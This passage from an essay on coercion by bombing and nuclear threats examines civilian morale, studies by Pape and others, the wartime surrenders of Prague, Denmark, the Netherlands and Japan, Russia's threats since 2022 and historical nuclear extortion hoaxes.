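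Japanese civilians blamed their leaders more often than they blamed the Americans, but they did not organise a revolt. They looked for food, shelter and a safe village. Low morale had some influence on the government through a peace faction, which feared disorder and expected little public support for a coup by those who wanted to fight on. But many other pressures also contributed to Japan's surrender.

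### Why demoralised people kept obeying

Police control explains much of the German case. In 1944 the Gestapo, the secret police, arrested about one German adult in 1,200 for a political or religious offence and about one worker in 1,000 for refusing to work. At those rates, almost everybody would have heard of someone who had been arrested. Japan's police also frightened people, although the Survey attributed much of their power to an older habit of deference.

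Bombing also made people depend more on the authorities. Families who lost their homes needed the state for ration cards, a room and transport out of the city. About five million Germans left their homes because of air raids, and many relied on officials to find them somewhere to live. One informant in Hamburg said the raids had driven middle-class residents closer to the Nazis, because only a victorious Germany could replace what they had lost.

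Apathy may have been more important than either. Someone who has spent the night in a cellar and the morning looking for water has little energy left for politics. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey found that exhausted people became easier to control. It described a population that had lost hope and carried on out of habit, which might look like resolve from the outside.

The evidence that anger at the attacker kept Germans fighting is weak. About a third of Germans blamed the Allies for the raids and about half did not. Of those who did not, three-fifths said that Germany had done the same thing to others. Only committed Nazis blamed the Allies more as the bombing got heavier. These answers came from people speaking to their occupiers, so the true level of hatred was probably higher. But much of the anger was directed at people within Germany. After a raid on Berlin in January 1943,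 the security police in Krefeld, a Rhineland city that had already been bombed, reported that residents were delighted and hoped the British would fly to the capital more often. Police informers had no reason to invent this reaction.

What people expected from defeat also mattered. The Japanese survey lists fear of the consequences of defeat first among the factors that sustained morale, and many Germans had long believed that defeat would be a calamity. The Allies were demanding unconditional surrender, so they offered very little assurance about what would happen afterwards. Most of the foreign workers in Germany, for whom the bombs brought liberation closer, got used to the raids, while only about a third of Germans did.

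### Pape's argument for denial

Governments, rather than publics, decide whether to surrender. In *Bombing to Win*, the political scientist Pape (1996) argues that coercion in conventional wars succeeds by exploiting an opponent's military weaknesses (denial), and that hurting civilians (punishment) adds little. He thinks people will usually endure more to keep their own territory than an outsider will to take it. But once a government believes it can no longer hold the territory, further suffering gains it nothing.

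Pape examined all 40 strategic air campaigns from the First World War to the Gulf War of 1991, and studied Germany, Japan, Korea, Vietnam and Iraq in detail. In *Hammer and Anvil*, which looks back on that work, he concludes that punishment is rarely, if ever, effective. He also warns that successful denial usually takes nearly as long and costs nearly as much as fighting to the finish.

Vietnam is Pape's clearest comparison because the same two sides were involved in both bombing campaigns. From 1965 to 1968, American aircraft bombed North Vietnam to make it end its insurgency in the South, and failed. In 1972, a similar campaign helped bring the North to an agreement and stopped its operations against the South for several years. The second campaign killed fewer civilians and did less economic damage, so greater punishment can't explain the better result. Pape argues that bombing worked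 better in 1972 because North Vietnam had switched from guerrilla warfare to a conventional invasion, and an army with tanks and supply lines is much easier to stop from the air.

By 1972 Washington was also demanding less, since it no longer insisted that North Vietnamese troops leave the South. A smaller demand makes any form of coercion more likely to succeed, which complicates the comparison.

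Pape accepts that punishing civilians may have worked in one case in a century, Kosovo. In 1999 NATO bombed Serbia for 11 weeks and killed about 500 Serb civilians before President Slobodan Milošević gave up control of the province. Pape thinks Milošević feared an invasion, because NATO had placed more than 35,000 combat troops on Kosovo's borders and was widening the roads in Albania.

Horowitz and Reiter (2001), in *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?*, tested similar ideas on all the attempts at coercion by air power that they could identify between 1917 and 1999. They used a probit model, which estimates how each factor changes the chance of success while holding the others fixed. Coercion was more likely to succeed when the target was militarily vulnerable, but greater civilian vulnerability made no detectable difference. Success was less likely when the attacker demanded a change of leadership.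 Similarly, governments in hostage crises have refused the parts of a demand that threatened their own power.

They also found that the target's type of government had no effect. If bombing worked through public demands, as Douhet argued, it should work better against democracies, whose leaders have more reason to listen to the public.

The finding is suggestive, but 53 cases are too few to settle it. With 19 successes and the cases split evenly between democracies and dictatorships, the success rates would have to differ by about 26 percentage points to be clearly distinguishable from chance. A real but moderate difference could therefore have gone undetected.

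The success rate of 36 per cent also depends on how success was defined. According to The Dish's *How Effective Is Air Power?* (2013), a blog post that reproduces the figures, an attacker succeeded only if the target met its demands without being attacked. On that definition, a campaign that made a government give in after months of bombing would count as a failure, and the rate would measure the effectiveness of threats more than that of bombing campaigns.

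### Objections to Pape

Critics dispute Pape's categories, cases and definition of success, and many of their objections appear in *'Bombing to Win' at 25* (Venable and Lukasik 2021). Pape counts coercion as successful only if the enemy surrenders long before complete military defeat. Under this definition, the bombing of Germany failed because Allied armies had to fight all the way to Berlin, even though the bombing made their advance much easier. The definition is reasonable for a study of coercion, but it makes bombing seem less useful than it was.

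Denial is also hard to separate from other strategies. Killing a general removes a leader and weakens an army, and cutting off a city's electricity disables air defences and leaves families in the dark. Someone who wants to classify a successful campaign as denial can usually find a military target in it. Venable and Lukasik put more weight than Pape does on NATO's attacks deep inside Serbia during the Kosovo war, which they think persuaded Serbs that the alliance was willing to destroy their country's infrastructure. If they are right, Serbs were moved by the prospect of further damage, since the civilian death toll was low by historical standards. But they agree with Pape that bombing is unlikely to make civilians revolt, especially in a totalitarian state.

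Gurantz (2022) raises a more damaging objection in *Does punishment work?*, arguing that researchers have looked mainly at major bombing campaigns, which happen only after a threat has failed. Suppose an attacker threatens to bomb the cities of 100 governments, and 60 give in at once. The attacker bombs the other 40, and four of them then surrender. A researcher who studies only the bombing campaigns will find that punishment works 10 per cent of the time, although 64 of the 100 governments gave in to the threat or the bombing. The governments that held out under bombing were also the most determined to begin with.

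Nobody knows how large this effect is, because a government that quietly avoids a confrontation leaves no bombing campaign to study. Germany did make Czechoslovakia submit in March 1939 without having to bomb it. Gurantz also notes that Pape left out cases with low stakes, where governments give way most easily. Gurantz's argument doesn't show that punishment works, but it does mean that threats to bomb could have a much better record than bombing campaigns, which have a poor one.

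### Did bombing turn Germans against Hitler?

The Survey's interviewers found more opposition to the Nazis in heavily bombed cities, but doubted that the bombs had caused it. Big industrial cities were the obvious targets, and they already had many anti-Nazi workers before the war. In *Bombs, Broadcasts and Resistance*, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2020) tried to separate the effect of the bombing from differences that already existed between the cities.

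The researchers measured resistance using treason trials in 1943 and 1944 before the People's Court, which the Nazis had set up for political crimes. The records cover almost 2,000 defendants and show where each act of resistance took place and when it began. The offences ranged from defeatist remarks and leaflets to plots to kill Hitler. The study covered more than 900 towns and cities.

Their first method used the range of the B-17, the main American heavy bomber, which with a full load could fly about 985 kilometres from its bases in eastern England to a target. Of the towns within that distance, 53 per cent were bombed, compared with fewer than 10 per cent of those beyond it. Towns just inside and just outside the limit should otherwise have been much alike, and the researchers found no sudden change there in income, population or support for the Nazis in 1933. Any jump in resistance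 at the limit would therefore probably be due to the bombing.

Such a jump occurred. Just inside the limit, the measure of bombing was 0.15 higher on a logarithmic scale and the measure of resistance was about 0.019 higher. Dividing the second number by the first gives about 0.12, which the researchers interpret as roughly 12 per cent more resistance when bombing doubles. A map can make this effect look larger than it is. According to the researchers' summary for VoxEU, 94 per cent of resistance occurred within range, but 85 per cent of the towns were also within range.

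The second method used wind, which shortens a bomber's round-trip range even when it helps the plane in one direction. In still air, a plane flying at 300 kilometres an hour needs six hours to reach a target 900 kilometres away and return. With a wind of 100 kilometres an hour behind it on the way out and against it on the way home, it needs 2.25 hours out and 4.5 hours back, or 45 minutes more in total. On windy days, the Allies therefore tended to bomb nearer targets. Wind is unlikely to turn people against their government by itself, so researchers can treat the differences in bombing it caused as roughly random.

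Adena and colleagues used daily wind speeds and each town's distance from England to predict how many bombs it received, then checked whether more resistance began in months when wind conditions had led to more bombing. Because they compared each town with itself over time, differences in towns' long-standing politics could not explain the result. Doubling the bombing increased the number of new resistance cases by 4.8 per cent. Later bombing did not predict earlier resistance, as it would have if the Allies had been bombing places where unrest was already growing.

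Treason trials include only the resistance that the police discovered. If the Gestapo became more suspicious after a raid, the number of cases might have risen even if resistance had not. The researchers therefore dated each case from when the resistance began rather than from the arrest, and controlled for the number of arrests. This reduces the problem but probably doesn't eliminate it, because neighbours who had lost their homes may also have become more willing to denounce one another.

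Radio strengthened the effect. Germans could listen illegally to the BBC's German service, which earned trust by admitting British defeats, but reception varied greatly because of hills and distance. A doubling of bombing increased resistance by 8.3 per cent where reception was best and had almost no effect where it was worst. A modest improvement in reception across Germany (one standard deviation) would have produced as much resistance as about 25 per cent more bombing. This suggests that raids undermined the regime partly by confirming the news people were already hearing that Germany was losing.

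Bombing also affected men fighting for the regime. The researchers followed 352 of Germany's most successful fighter pilots, who shot down 1.9 Allied aircraft a month on average. After the first raid on a pilot's home town, his monthly total fell by about 0.4 to 0.6. His risk of being killed, captured or otherwise permanently out of combat fell too, by at least a quarter, which suggests he was taking fewer chances. The decline was no smaller among pilots stationed hundreds of kilometres from home, so damage to their airfields doesn't explain it.

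These results are the strongest evidence that bombing can turn people against their own government, and they contradict the Survey's view that opposition came only from people who were already hostile to the Nazis. But the trials involved fewer than 2,000 defendants in a country of about 70 million, and many were tried only for something they had said. Adena and colleagues acknowledge that there was no mass uprising, which they attribute largely to the Gestapo.

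### Vietnam, Ukraine and Iran

Bombing also weakened support for the government in South Vietnam, but there the government's own ally dropped the bombs. In *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin (2018) examined a computer system that American planners used to help choose targets. The system gave each hamlet a security score and rounded it to a whole grade. Two hamlets with almost identical scores could therefore get different grades, and the one with the worse grade was more likely to be bombed, so comparing such hamlets is close to an experiment.

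Dell and Querubin found that bombing weakened local government and increased the military and political activity of the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents. Villagers who lost faith in the government could turn to the insurgents, whereas a German who lost faith in Hitler could not easily join an organised rival that already controlled the next village. The evidence from Vietnam therefore supports the idea that people blame a government that fails to protect them, but it offers little guidance on whether they would make that government surrender to a foreign attacker.

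More recent wars have produced no sudden collapse of the kind Douhet predicted. Russia began a sustained campaign against Ukraine's power stations in October 2022, and Kyiv did not accept Moscow's terms that winter. In June 2025, while Israel was bombing Iran, Israel's prime minister urged Iranians to rise up against their rulers, but no uprising followed during the 12 days of fighting. Neither case shows what the bombing itself did to public opinion, because Ukrainians were also resisting an invading army and Israel was mainly attacking military and nuclear targets.

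### Where the chain breaks

The first two links mostly hold. Raids frightened people everywhere, and in Germany and Japan they clearly lowered morale. But fear alone did not reliably predict resolve. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey found that convinced Nazis were also frightened, but were much less willing than other Germans to give up.

Bombing failed to produce effective public pressure for peace for different reasons in different countries. Germans and Japanese often wanted the war to end, but they had no safe way to say so and no election in which to vote for peace. The British had more freedom. Parliament had forced out a prime minister in May 1940, and people complained loudly about how the authorities handled the raids, yet few of them asked for peace. A better explanation than police control is that the British still thought they could hold out and feared what a German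 victory would bring. Denial and assurance are meant to change those beliefs.

There is therefore little evidence that bombing hardens a whole population. Some people became more determined for a time, and some of those who had lost everything became more dependent on victory. Far more people became tired, frightened and disillusioned with their leaders. Their governments could go on fighting because disillusioned people still went to work, and an attacker could have mistaken this obedience for resolve.

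All of this evidence comes from raids that most people survived. About 22 million Germans lived in places that the Allies bombed, and the bombing killed roughly 305,000 of them, or 1.4 per cent. In Britain, bombing killed a little over 0.1 per cent of the population during the whole war. People could expect to live through the next raid, and could learn where to shelter or decide to leave. Governments could lose a large part of a city and still have most of its workers. Nobody can adapt in the same way to a single attack that kills nearly everyone in a city. Pape limits his claim about punishment to conventional weapons.

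## When has a threat of mass destruction produced surrender?

Leaders threatened with the immediate destruction of a city may have only hours to answer. Four governments surrendered in roughly these circumstances between 1939 and 1945. Each was also losing a war, or about to lose one, so it is hard to separate the effects of the threat to civilians from those of military hopelessness. Because all four gave in, these cases can't show how often such threats work. Norway is a useful comparison because it refused almost the same ultimatum as Denmark on the same morning.

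### Prague, March 1939

Czechoslovakia could barely defend itself by March 1939. The Munich agreement of September 1938 had given Germany the borderlands where the Czechs had built their fortifications, and Slovakia declared independence on 14 March. That day the president, Emil Hácha, a 66-year-old former judge, took a train to Berlin to see Hitler.

Hitler and the Czech president, Hácha, met at 1.15 a.m. The German diplomat Walther Hewel took the minutes, *Record of a meeting between Hitler and Czech president Hacha*. Hitler said that his army would invade at six that morning. If the Czechs fought, he would crush them, and if they did not, he would allow them autonomy and "a certain amount of national freedom." He added that Germany would send a division for every Czech battalion. Hácha answered that resistance would be foolish, and asked how he could stop a whole nation from resisting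 with only four hours to do it.

After an hour Hácha left the room for talks with other German leaders, including Hermann Göring, the head of the air force. The prosecution at Nuremberg said Göring had threatened to lay half of Prague in ruins within two hours if any Germans died (trial transcript on the history website PHDN, 1945). Hácha was so exhausted that he needed a doctor. He signed at 4.30 a.m., placing the fate of the Czech people in Hitler's hands, though the timeline in WW2DB's *15 Mar 1939* lists him as giving in at 3.55.

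Göring admitted making the threat but gave a different account of its purpose. That May, he told the British ambassador that the government in Prague had already agreed by telephone but had warned that it could not guarantee every battalion would hold its fire. He said he then threatened the city to protect German soldiers. The ambassador's letter appears in the Nuremberg Trials Project's *British Blue Book* (1939). Göring obviously wanted the agreement to look voluntary, but in Hewel's minutes Hácha also calls resistance foolish before those talks began. The minutes are hardly neutral either, since Hewel left out the bombing threat. Most likely the coming invasion had already convinced Hácha, and the threat to Prague hurried his signature and discouraged any last-minute shooting.

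The Czech public had no part in the decision of March 1939, and most Czechs were asleep while Hácha negotiated. In September 1938, when the country still had its fortifications, huge crowds had protested against giving up the borderlands and brought down the cabinet that agreed to it. The next cabinet mobilised the army but accepted the Munich terms a week later.

Hitler's promise of autonomy proved nearly worthless. Germany ruled the Czech lands directly in all but name and murdered almost 80,000 of their Jews.

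### Denmark, April 1940

German troops began crossing the Danish border at about 4.10 a.m. on 9 April 1940. Ten minutes later the German envoy handed the foreign minister, Peter Munch, a memorandum demanding that Denmark accept occupation, according to the Danish national archives' booklet *Invasionen 9. april* (2020). The envoy said bombers would soon be over Copenhagen, with orders not to bomb until further notice. According to a contemporary account reproduced by PHDN, he warned of "the most terrible consequences" if the Danes resisted and promised to respect their territory and political independence.

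About 800 German soldiers landed in Copenhagen harbour around five and captured the army's headquarters without a fight. The British minister wrote in his *Report to Lord Halifax on the German occupation of Denmark* (Smith, 1940) that a large fleet of bombers flew low over the city. The king, senior ministers and military chiefs met at the palace at 5.30 while the royal guard exchanged fire with the Germans nearby. At six they decided to stop fighting, although the army's commander, General William Prior, wanted to continue. The order took two hours to reach the troops near the border. Bunkermuseum Hanstholm's *9th April 1940* gives the Danish death toll as 16.

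In *Besættelsestiden 1940-1945*, Olesen (2014) attributes Denmark's surrender to Germany's military superiority. About 16,000 largely unprepared Danes with seven modern fighter planes faced more than 30,000 Germans with 240 aircraft. *German occupation (1940-1945)*, a summary by Denmark's national museum (Nationalmuseet), adds that the government feared heavy bombing of Danish towns. The ministers had half an hour to weigh these two reasons to surrender.

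Norway's response suggests the military position mattered more. Its cabinet received a very similar ultimatum before dawn that day and refused it almost at once, although German bombers could reach Oslo too. Norway had mountains to retreat into and could hope for British help. Its coastal guns sank the cruiser *Blücher*, which was carrying troops to seize the capital, and the delay let the king and cabinet escape. Norwegian forces fought for two months. The Danish government had nowhere to retreat to, and German soldiers were already a few streets away.

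*Spærretid* (Dalsager, Hemmersam and colleagues, 2005) reports that Danes learned of the surrender that morning from the radio, posters and newspapers, which told them very little. The two main opposition parties joined the government but insisted that the old cabinet take sole responsibility for surrendering. In the March 1943 election, turnout was almost 90 per cent and the coalition parties won more than nine in ten votes. This suggests that most Danes had accepted the policy of cooperation, although the election took place under occupation and the government had banned the Communists.

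Germany kept its promise better in Denmark than in Prague, largely because doing so let it occupy the country with fewer troops and administrators, as long as Danish officials kept order and Danish farms sent food. The elected government lasted until August 1943, when it refused a German demand to impose the death penalty for sabotage. That October the Germans tried to round up Denmark's Jews, but more than 7,000 escaped to Sweden.

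### The Netherlands, May 1940

The Dutch had been fighting for four days when they received an ultimatum. German forces had broken their main defensive line, tanks had reached the southern side of Rotterdam, and the queen and cabinet had fled to England, leaving General Henri Winkelman, the commander-in-chief, in charge.

On the morning of 14 May the Germans threatened to destroy Rotterdam unless it surrendered. The city's commander, Colonel Pieter Scharroo, saw no reason to surrender, and Winkelman supported him, according to TracesOfWar's *Bombardment of Rotterdam, May 14th, 1940*. The ultimatum was an untidy handwritten note without a proper signature, so Scharroo asked for a signed one. The Germans supplied it and set a new deadline for later that afternoon, but their bombers arrived before then, at about half past one. The raid killed between 600 and 900 people and left 80,000 homeless,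 according to the Anne Frank House.

The Germans then threatened Utrecht. According to a description on Oorlogsbronnen, a Dutch archive portal, they warned in a leaflet that the city could suffer the fate of Warsaw, which German aircraft and artillery had devastated the previous September. Within hours, Winkelman decided to surrender, and at seven that evening the troops were told by broadcast to stop fighting.

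His surrender order said he wanted "to spare the civil population", but the fuller text published by Osprey Publishing also says that the enemy's superior weapons had broken Dutch resistance. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's catalogue entry for the leaflet, *Ultimatum to Surrender* (1940), credits the threat to Utrecht with persuading the Dutch. The Anne Frank House mentions both that threat and the hopelessness of the situation.

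The timing suggests that the threat mattered more here than in Prague or Copenhagen. The Dutch military position was almost as bad in the morning, when Winkelman refused, as in the afternoon, when he gave in. In between, the bombing had shown that the Germans would carry out their threat. The Dutch would probably have lost within days even without the bombing, so it hastened the surrender but did not decide who would win.

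Winkelman's surrender also ended only part of the Dutch war effort. The government in London, the navy and the colonies kept fighting, and troops in the province of Zeeland held out for a few days. A New Zealand newspaper's report from London, *Dutch Capitulation*, noted surprise at the decision. Nobody had consulted the Dutch public, who heard about it on the radio. The occupiers went on to deport and murder about 102,000 of the country's 140,000 Jews.

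### Japan, August 1945

On 26 July 1945 the United States, Britain and China told Japan to surrender unconditionally or face "prompt and utter destruction." The prime minister, Kantaro Suzuki, publicly dismissed the demand. An American aircraft dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August. The Soviet Union declared war two days later and invaded Japanese-held Manchuria early on 9 August. The second atomic bomb hit Nagasaki that morning, while the six men of Japan's Supreme War Council debated whether to surrender. Estimates of the deaths from the two bombs range from about 110,000 to 210,000.

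The council split evenly. Three members would accept the Allied terms if the emperor kept his throne. The others also wanted Japan to disarm its own forces, try its own war criminals and avoid or limit an occupation. Emperor Hirohito broke the tie at about two in the morning on 10 August in favour of the single condition. Washington replied that the emperor would be subject to the Allied commander. This caused another deadlock, and Hirohito intervened again on 14 August. That night, some army officers tried and failed to stop the surrender by seizing the palace.

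Sadao Asada argues in *The Shock of the Atomic Bomb and Japan's Decision to Surrender* (1998) that the bombs were decisive. Hirohito told his foreign minister on 8 August, before the Soviet attack, that the new weapon meant Japan must end the war, and Prime Minister Suzuki asked for a council meeting the same day. Hirohito also mentioned "a new and most cruel bomb" in his surrender broadcast. The army had planned to inflict such heavy losses on an American landing that Washington would offer better terms. The bomb undermined that plan because the United States could destroy cities one by one and might never need to land.

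The ministers overestimated the danger. The war minister told the cabinet that the Americans might have 100 atomic bombs and that Tokyo could be next. His information came from a captured American pilot who knew nothing about the bomb and had invented an answer under torture. The United States would not have had a third bomb ready for at least another week.

In *Racing the Enemy*, Tsuyoshi Hasegawa (2005) gives more weight to the Soviet attack. The invasion ended Japanese leaders' hope that Moscow would help them negotiate a peace, and it exposed the weakly defended north of the country. The council met within hours of the attack but had not met in the three days after Hiroshima. When Hirohito explained the surrender to his troops on 17 August, he cited the Soviet entry into the war and did not mention the bomb. Ward Wilson's *The Winning Weapon?* (2007) adds that Hiroshima ranked second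 in deaths among the 68 cities bombed that summer, but only 17th in the proportion of the city destroyed. Japan's leaders had not surrendered when dozens of other cities burned, so they had no obvious reason to surrender over the loss of one more.

Asada's evidence that Suzuki asked for the council meeting on 8 August, before the Soviets attacked, weakens the argument based on the council's delay. Wilson's ranking also leaves out the fact that one plane destroyed Hiroshima, while burning a city with ordinary bombs took hundreds of bombers.

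A third account emphasises the blockade and the expected invasion. American submarines and mines had cut off most of Japan's imports, and food was short. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's 1946 summary report concluded that Japan would have surrendered before the end of 1945 even without the atomic bombs, the Soviet attack or a planned invasion. The historian Barton Bernstein later reexamined the Survey's interviews with Japanese leaders and found that they did not support such confidence. Pape also thinks the bombing of cities mattered little. He argues that the blockade, the threat of invasion and the Soviet attack convinced Japan's leaders that they could not defend the home islands. The blockade explains why Japan was close to defeat, but it explains less well why the emperor chose 10 August, because it had been causing severe shortages for months.

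Historians cannot cleanly separate the effect of the Hiroshima bomb from that of the Soviet invasion, because the two came three days apart and the men who decided to surrender cited both. The navy minister, Mitsumasa Yonai, called them gifts from the gods because they let Japan stop fighting without admitting that conditions at home were forcing it to. The public influenced the decision almost only through the leaders' fear of unrest, and most Japanese learned of the surrender from the emperor's radio broadcast on 15 August.

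### Pape's nuclear exception

Pape exempts nuclear weapons from his rule that hurting civilians rarely works. A government can decide that its territory is worth the losses from conventional bombing, but a nuclear attack could kill most of the population in a day, and no shelter programme or air defence could prevent it. That harm would outweigh almost anything a government might be defending, so punishment ought to succeed even against a government whose army could still hold its ground. Thomas Schelling had similarly argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a state with nuclear weapons no longer has to defeat an enemy's army before it can devastate the enemy's country.

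The exception depends on the target being unable to retaliate in kind. If the target can retaliate, the attacker would risk its own cities by carrying out the threat, which makes the threat much harder to believe.

This argument is theoretical and has very little historical support. Japan is the only country to have suffered a nuclear attack, and Pape attributes its surrender mainly to military weakness. By his own account, no government has surrendered because of nuclear punishment alone.

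### Do nuclear states get their way more often?

*Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, 2013) tested whether nuclear weapons help a state compel others. It used a dataset of more than 200 threats between 1918 and 2001 in which one state demanded that another change its behaviour and threatened force if it refused. Threats by nuclear states succeeded about 20 per cent of the time, compared with about 32 per cent for other states. Nuclear states still had no advantage after the analysis controlled for factors such as military strength and the stakes.

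The raw gap does not show that nuclear weapons make threats less effective. If a quarter of 200 threats came from nuclear states, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. But those figures would be surprising if nuclear weapons gave a big advantage.

Sechser and Fuhrmann offer two explanations. A state that wants territory usually has to be able to seize it, and nuclear weapons are poorly suited to that. Using them would also have severe consequences for the state, including the hostility of the rest of the world, so targets doubt that any state would do it over a limited dispute. They argue that deterrence is easier because a threat to use nuclear weapons in self-defense is more believable.

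Matthew Kroenig (2013) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*. He compared each pair of opponents in 20 crises between nuclear-armed states. The side with the larger arsenal got what it wanted in 54 per cent of cases, and the other side in about 15 per cent. Kroenig argues that a crisis between nuclear powers is a contest over who will run the greater risk of war, and that a state that would suffer less in such a war can accept more risk. In *Winning with the Bomb*, Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal (2009) also found that nuclear states tended to prevail in crises against opponents without nuclear weapons.

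These studies measure different things. A state that successfully resists a demand can count as the winner of a crisis, so Kroenig's figures mix deterrence with compellence. His sample of twenty crises is also small, and several of his pairs come from the same crisis, so they aren't independent. The better-armed side was often the United States, which had other advantages.

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 shows how hard it can be to name a winner. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev withdrew his missiles from Cuba, and people usually count this as an American victory. But President Kennedy publicly promised not to invade the island and privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. His officials hid the agreement on Turkey for years, much as leaders facing kidnappers have disguised their deals.

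A nuclear threat can appear to work when other pressures led to the concession. In November 1956 the Soviet premier hinted at rocket attacks on Britain and France, which had invaded Egypt to take back the Suez Canal. Both countries accepted a ceasefire the next day, but the American refusal to support the falling pound better explains Britain's decision.

Most of Sechser and Fuhrmann's nuclear states never threatened to use nuclear weapons, and their targets had little reason to expect it. The study is good evidence that merely owning the weapons doesn't make others comply, but much weaker evidence about ultimatums that the target fully believes. Gurantz's objection to research on bombing also applies here, because the dataset omits governments that give way before anyone makes an explicit threat.

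### Russia's nuclear threats since 2022

When Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, President Vladimir Putin warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences "such as you have never seen in your entire history." Three days later he put Russia's nuclear forces on special alert. In September, as his army retreated, he announced the annexation of four Ukrainian regions, promised to defend Russian territory by all available means and said he was not bluffing.

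These threats did not make Ukraine surrender or stop its counter-attacks. The clearest test came in November 2022, when Ukrainian troops retook the city of Kherson, which Putin had declared part of Russia six weeks earlier. Bob Woodward's *War* (2024) reports that American intelligence agencies put the chance of nuclear use as high as 50 per cent if Russian forces in the region collapsed. Russia withdrew them across the Dnipro river instead. Ukraine had a working army, a government that expected occupation to be brutal, and a public that mostly told pollsters it would fight on even after a nuclear strike.

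The threats had more influence on the countries arming Ukraine. President Biden ruled out sending troops or enforcing a no-fly zone, saying that a direct clash between NATO and Russia would be World War III. His administration also delayed sending some weapons, at least partly because it feared escalation.

| Western decision | Early position | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rocket artillery | In May 2022 Biden refused rockets that could strike into Russia | Shorter-range rockets arrived in June 2022, after Ukraine promised not to fire them into Russia |
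| American long-range missiles (ATACMS) | Withheld in 2022 | First delivered in October 2023, and a longer-range version in spring 2024 |
| F-16 fighters | Biden said no in January 2023 | Allies began delivering them in summer 2024 |
| Use of ATACMS inside Russia | Forbidden | Allowed in November 2024 |

Two days after news of that last decision, Putin approved a doctrine that broadened the conditions for using nuclear weapons. Two days after that, Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile without a nuclear warhead at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, but no nuclear attack followed.

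The delays had other causes besides fear of Russia's arsenal. The Pentagon worried about its own stocks of missiles, and pilots and mechanics needed training. Putin's words may also have added fairly little, since Western leaders would probably have avoided fighting Russia directly because of the weapons alone. Still, officials repeatedly cited the risk of escalation, and the delays gave Russia time to fortify its lines and move aircraft and depots out of range.

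This broadly fits the distinction that Sechser and Fuhrmann draw. Russia's threats failed to compel Ukraine, but they helped to deter Ukraine's allies from intervening and slowed their aid. This partial success would be easy to overlook, because a missile that arrives a year late doesn't look like a concession, even though Russia benefited from the delay.

### Private nuclear extortion

People without state backing have also made nuclear threats, though none is known to have had a nuclear bomb. In October 1970, the city of Orlando, Florida, received a demand for $1 million and safe passage out of the country, along with a sketch of a hydrogen bomb. Experts could not immediately dismiss the drawing. The police traced it to a 14-year-old boy.

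In May 1974 someone sent a letter threatening to explode a nuclear bomb in Boston unless the authorities paid $200,000. The government hurriedly assembled scientists with radiation detectors, but they were badly prepared to search a city. According to later accounts, FBI agents left a bag of fake money at the drop site and nobody collected it. The threat was a hoax. That November the Atomic Energy Commission gave its Nevada office responsibility for finding hidden nuclear devices, and the unit formed to do this became the Nuclear Emergency Search Team, or NEST.

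Some later extortionists had real radioactive material. In January 1979 a temporary worker at a nuclear fuel plant in Wilmington, North Carolina, stole about 66 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, which could not have produced a nuclear explosion. He sent the manager a sample and threatened to scatter the rest in an American city unless he received $100,000. The FBI caught him within days, and he went to prison. In November 1995 Chechen fighters told Russian journalists where to find a container of radioactive caesium in a Moscow park, to show that they could do worse if the war in Chechnya continued. Russian officials played down the danger and made no concession.

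When American officials received a nuclear threat, specialists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory judged whether the writer understood the physics, had a practical plan, and sounded serious. They also compared letters with published books, since some hoaxers copied technical passages from novels. If a threat seemed credible enough, the Nuclear Emergency Search Team (NEST) searched with detectors hidden in vans and briefcases to avoid causing panic. In its first two decades, NEST heard of more than 100 threats and sent people out for about 30. All of the threats proved false.

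Officials usually didn't have to choose between paying and losing a city. They checked the threat, searched for the device and sometimes pretended to pay to catch the sender. They also kept the threats secret, so nobody learned whether Bostonians would have wanted the city to pay $200,000. The record shows that governments are good at handling bluffs, but it includes no case in which an extortionist proved that they had a working bomb.

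### The conditions for surrender

| Surrender | Time to decide | Who decided | What the attacker offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prague, 1939 | About three hours | A president, after telephoning his government | Autonomy under German rule |
| Denmark, 1940 | Less than two hours | The king, ministers and military chiefs | Occupation, with its own government |
| Netherlands, 1940 | A few hours after the bombing of Rotterdam | One general | An end to the bombing |
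| Japan, 1945 | Four days after Hiroshima for the first offer, eight for the final one | Six council members, the cabinet and the emperor | Survival as a nation, with the throne in doubt |

Governments facing kidnappers have refused demands that threatened their power, yet these four gave up control of their countries, mainly because refusing would probably not have preserved it. If Hácha had fought instead of signing that morning, he would still have lost the country within the week. Leaders give up much less when they concede something the attacker is about to take anyway, so the lives saved count for more. Leaders who still had some way of fighting on, as in Norway and Ukraine, refused. But hopelessness alone did not always produce surrender, since Japan's leaders had known for months that they could not win before they surrendered.

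The threats were also believable and immediate. German bombers were over Copenhagen while the ministers talked, and Rotterdam was burning when Winkelman considered the threat to Utrecht. That morning, Winkelman had seen no reason to act on an unsigned note. Nuclear states with limited demands and hoaxers with no bomb have both struggled to convince anyone that they would carry out their threats.

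None of the attackers demanded anything worse than the attack. Leaders could expect most of their people to survive an occupation, and most did. Jews in the Czech lands and the Netherlands could not expect that, although nobody who signed in 1939 or 1940 could have known how many the Germans would kill. Surrender looks much less attractive to a government that expects a massacre afterwards. Many Ukrainians expected one after seeing what Russian troops did in Bucha, near Kyiv, in the spring of 2022.

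A small group made each of these decisions, so it could surrender before opponents organised. In the Netherlands, Winkelman needed nobody's consent, because the ministers who might have argued with him had sailed for England the day before. In Japan, where more men had to agree, the decision took days and nearly set off a coup. Secrecy and haste allow leaders to give in without facing the public, but don't make them want to. Norway's cabinet was also small, and it refused just as quickly.

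## Do attacks rally people behind their governments?

An attack may make leaders more popular with voters. Political scientists use the term "rally effect" for a short-term rise in support for leaders or institutions after an attack or crisis. John Mueller (1970) published the first systematic study, *Presidential Popularity from Truman to Johnson*. Between 1945 and the beginning of 1969, Gallup asked Americans about 300 times whether they approved of how the president was doing his job. Mueller tried to explain changes in approval using the president's time in office, economic slumps, wars and major international events.

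According to *Anatomy of a Rally Effect* (Hetherington and Nelson, 2003), Mueller argued in a 1973 book that to produce a rally, an event had to be international, involve the United States and its president directly, and be "specific, dramatic, and sharply focused". Bad news raised approval about as much as good news. John F. Kennedy's rating peaked after the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, although Mueller pointed out that Kennedy was also new in office and had not yet disappointed many people.

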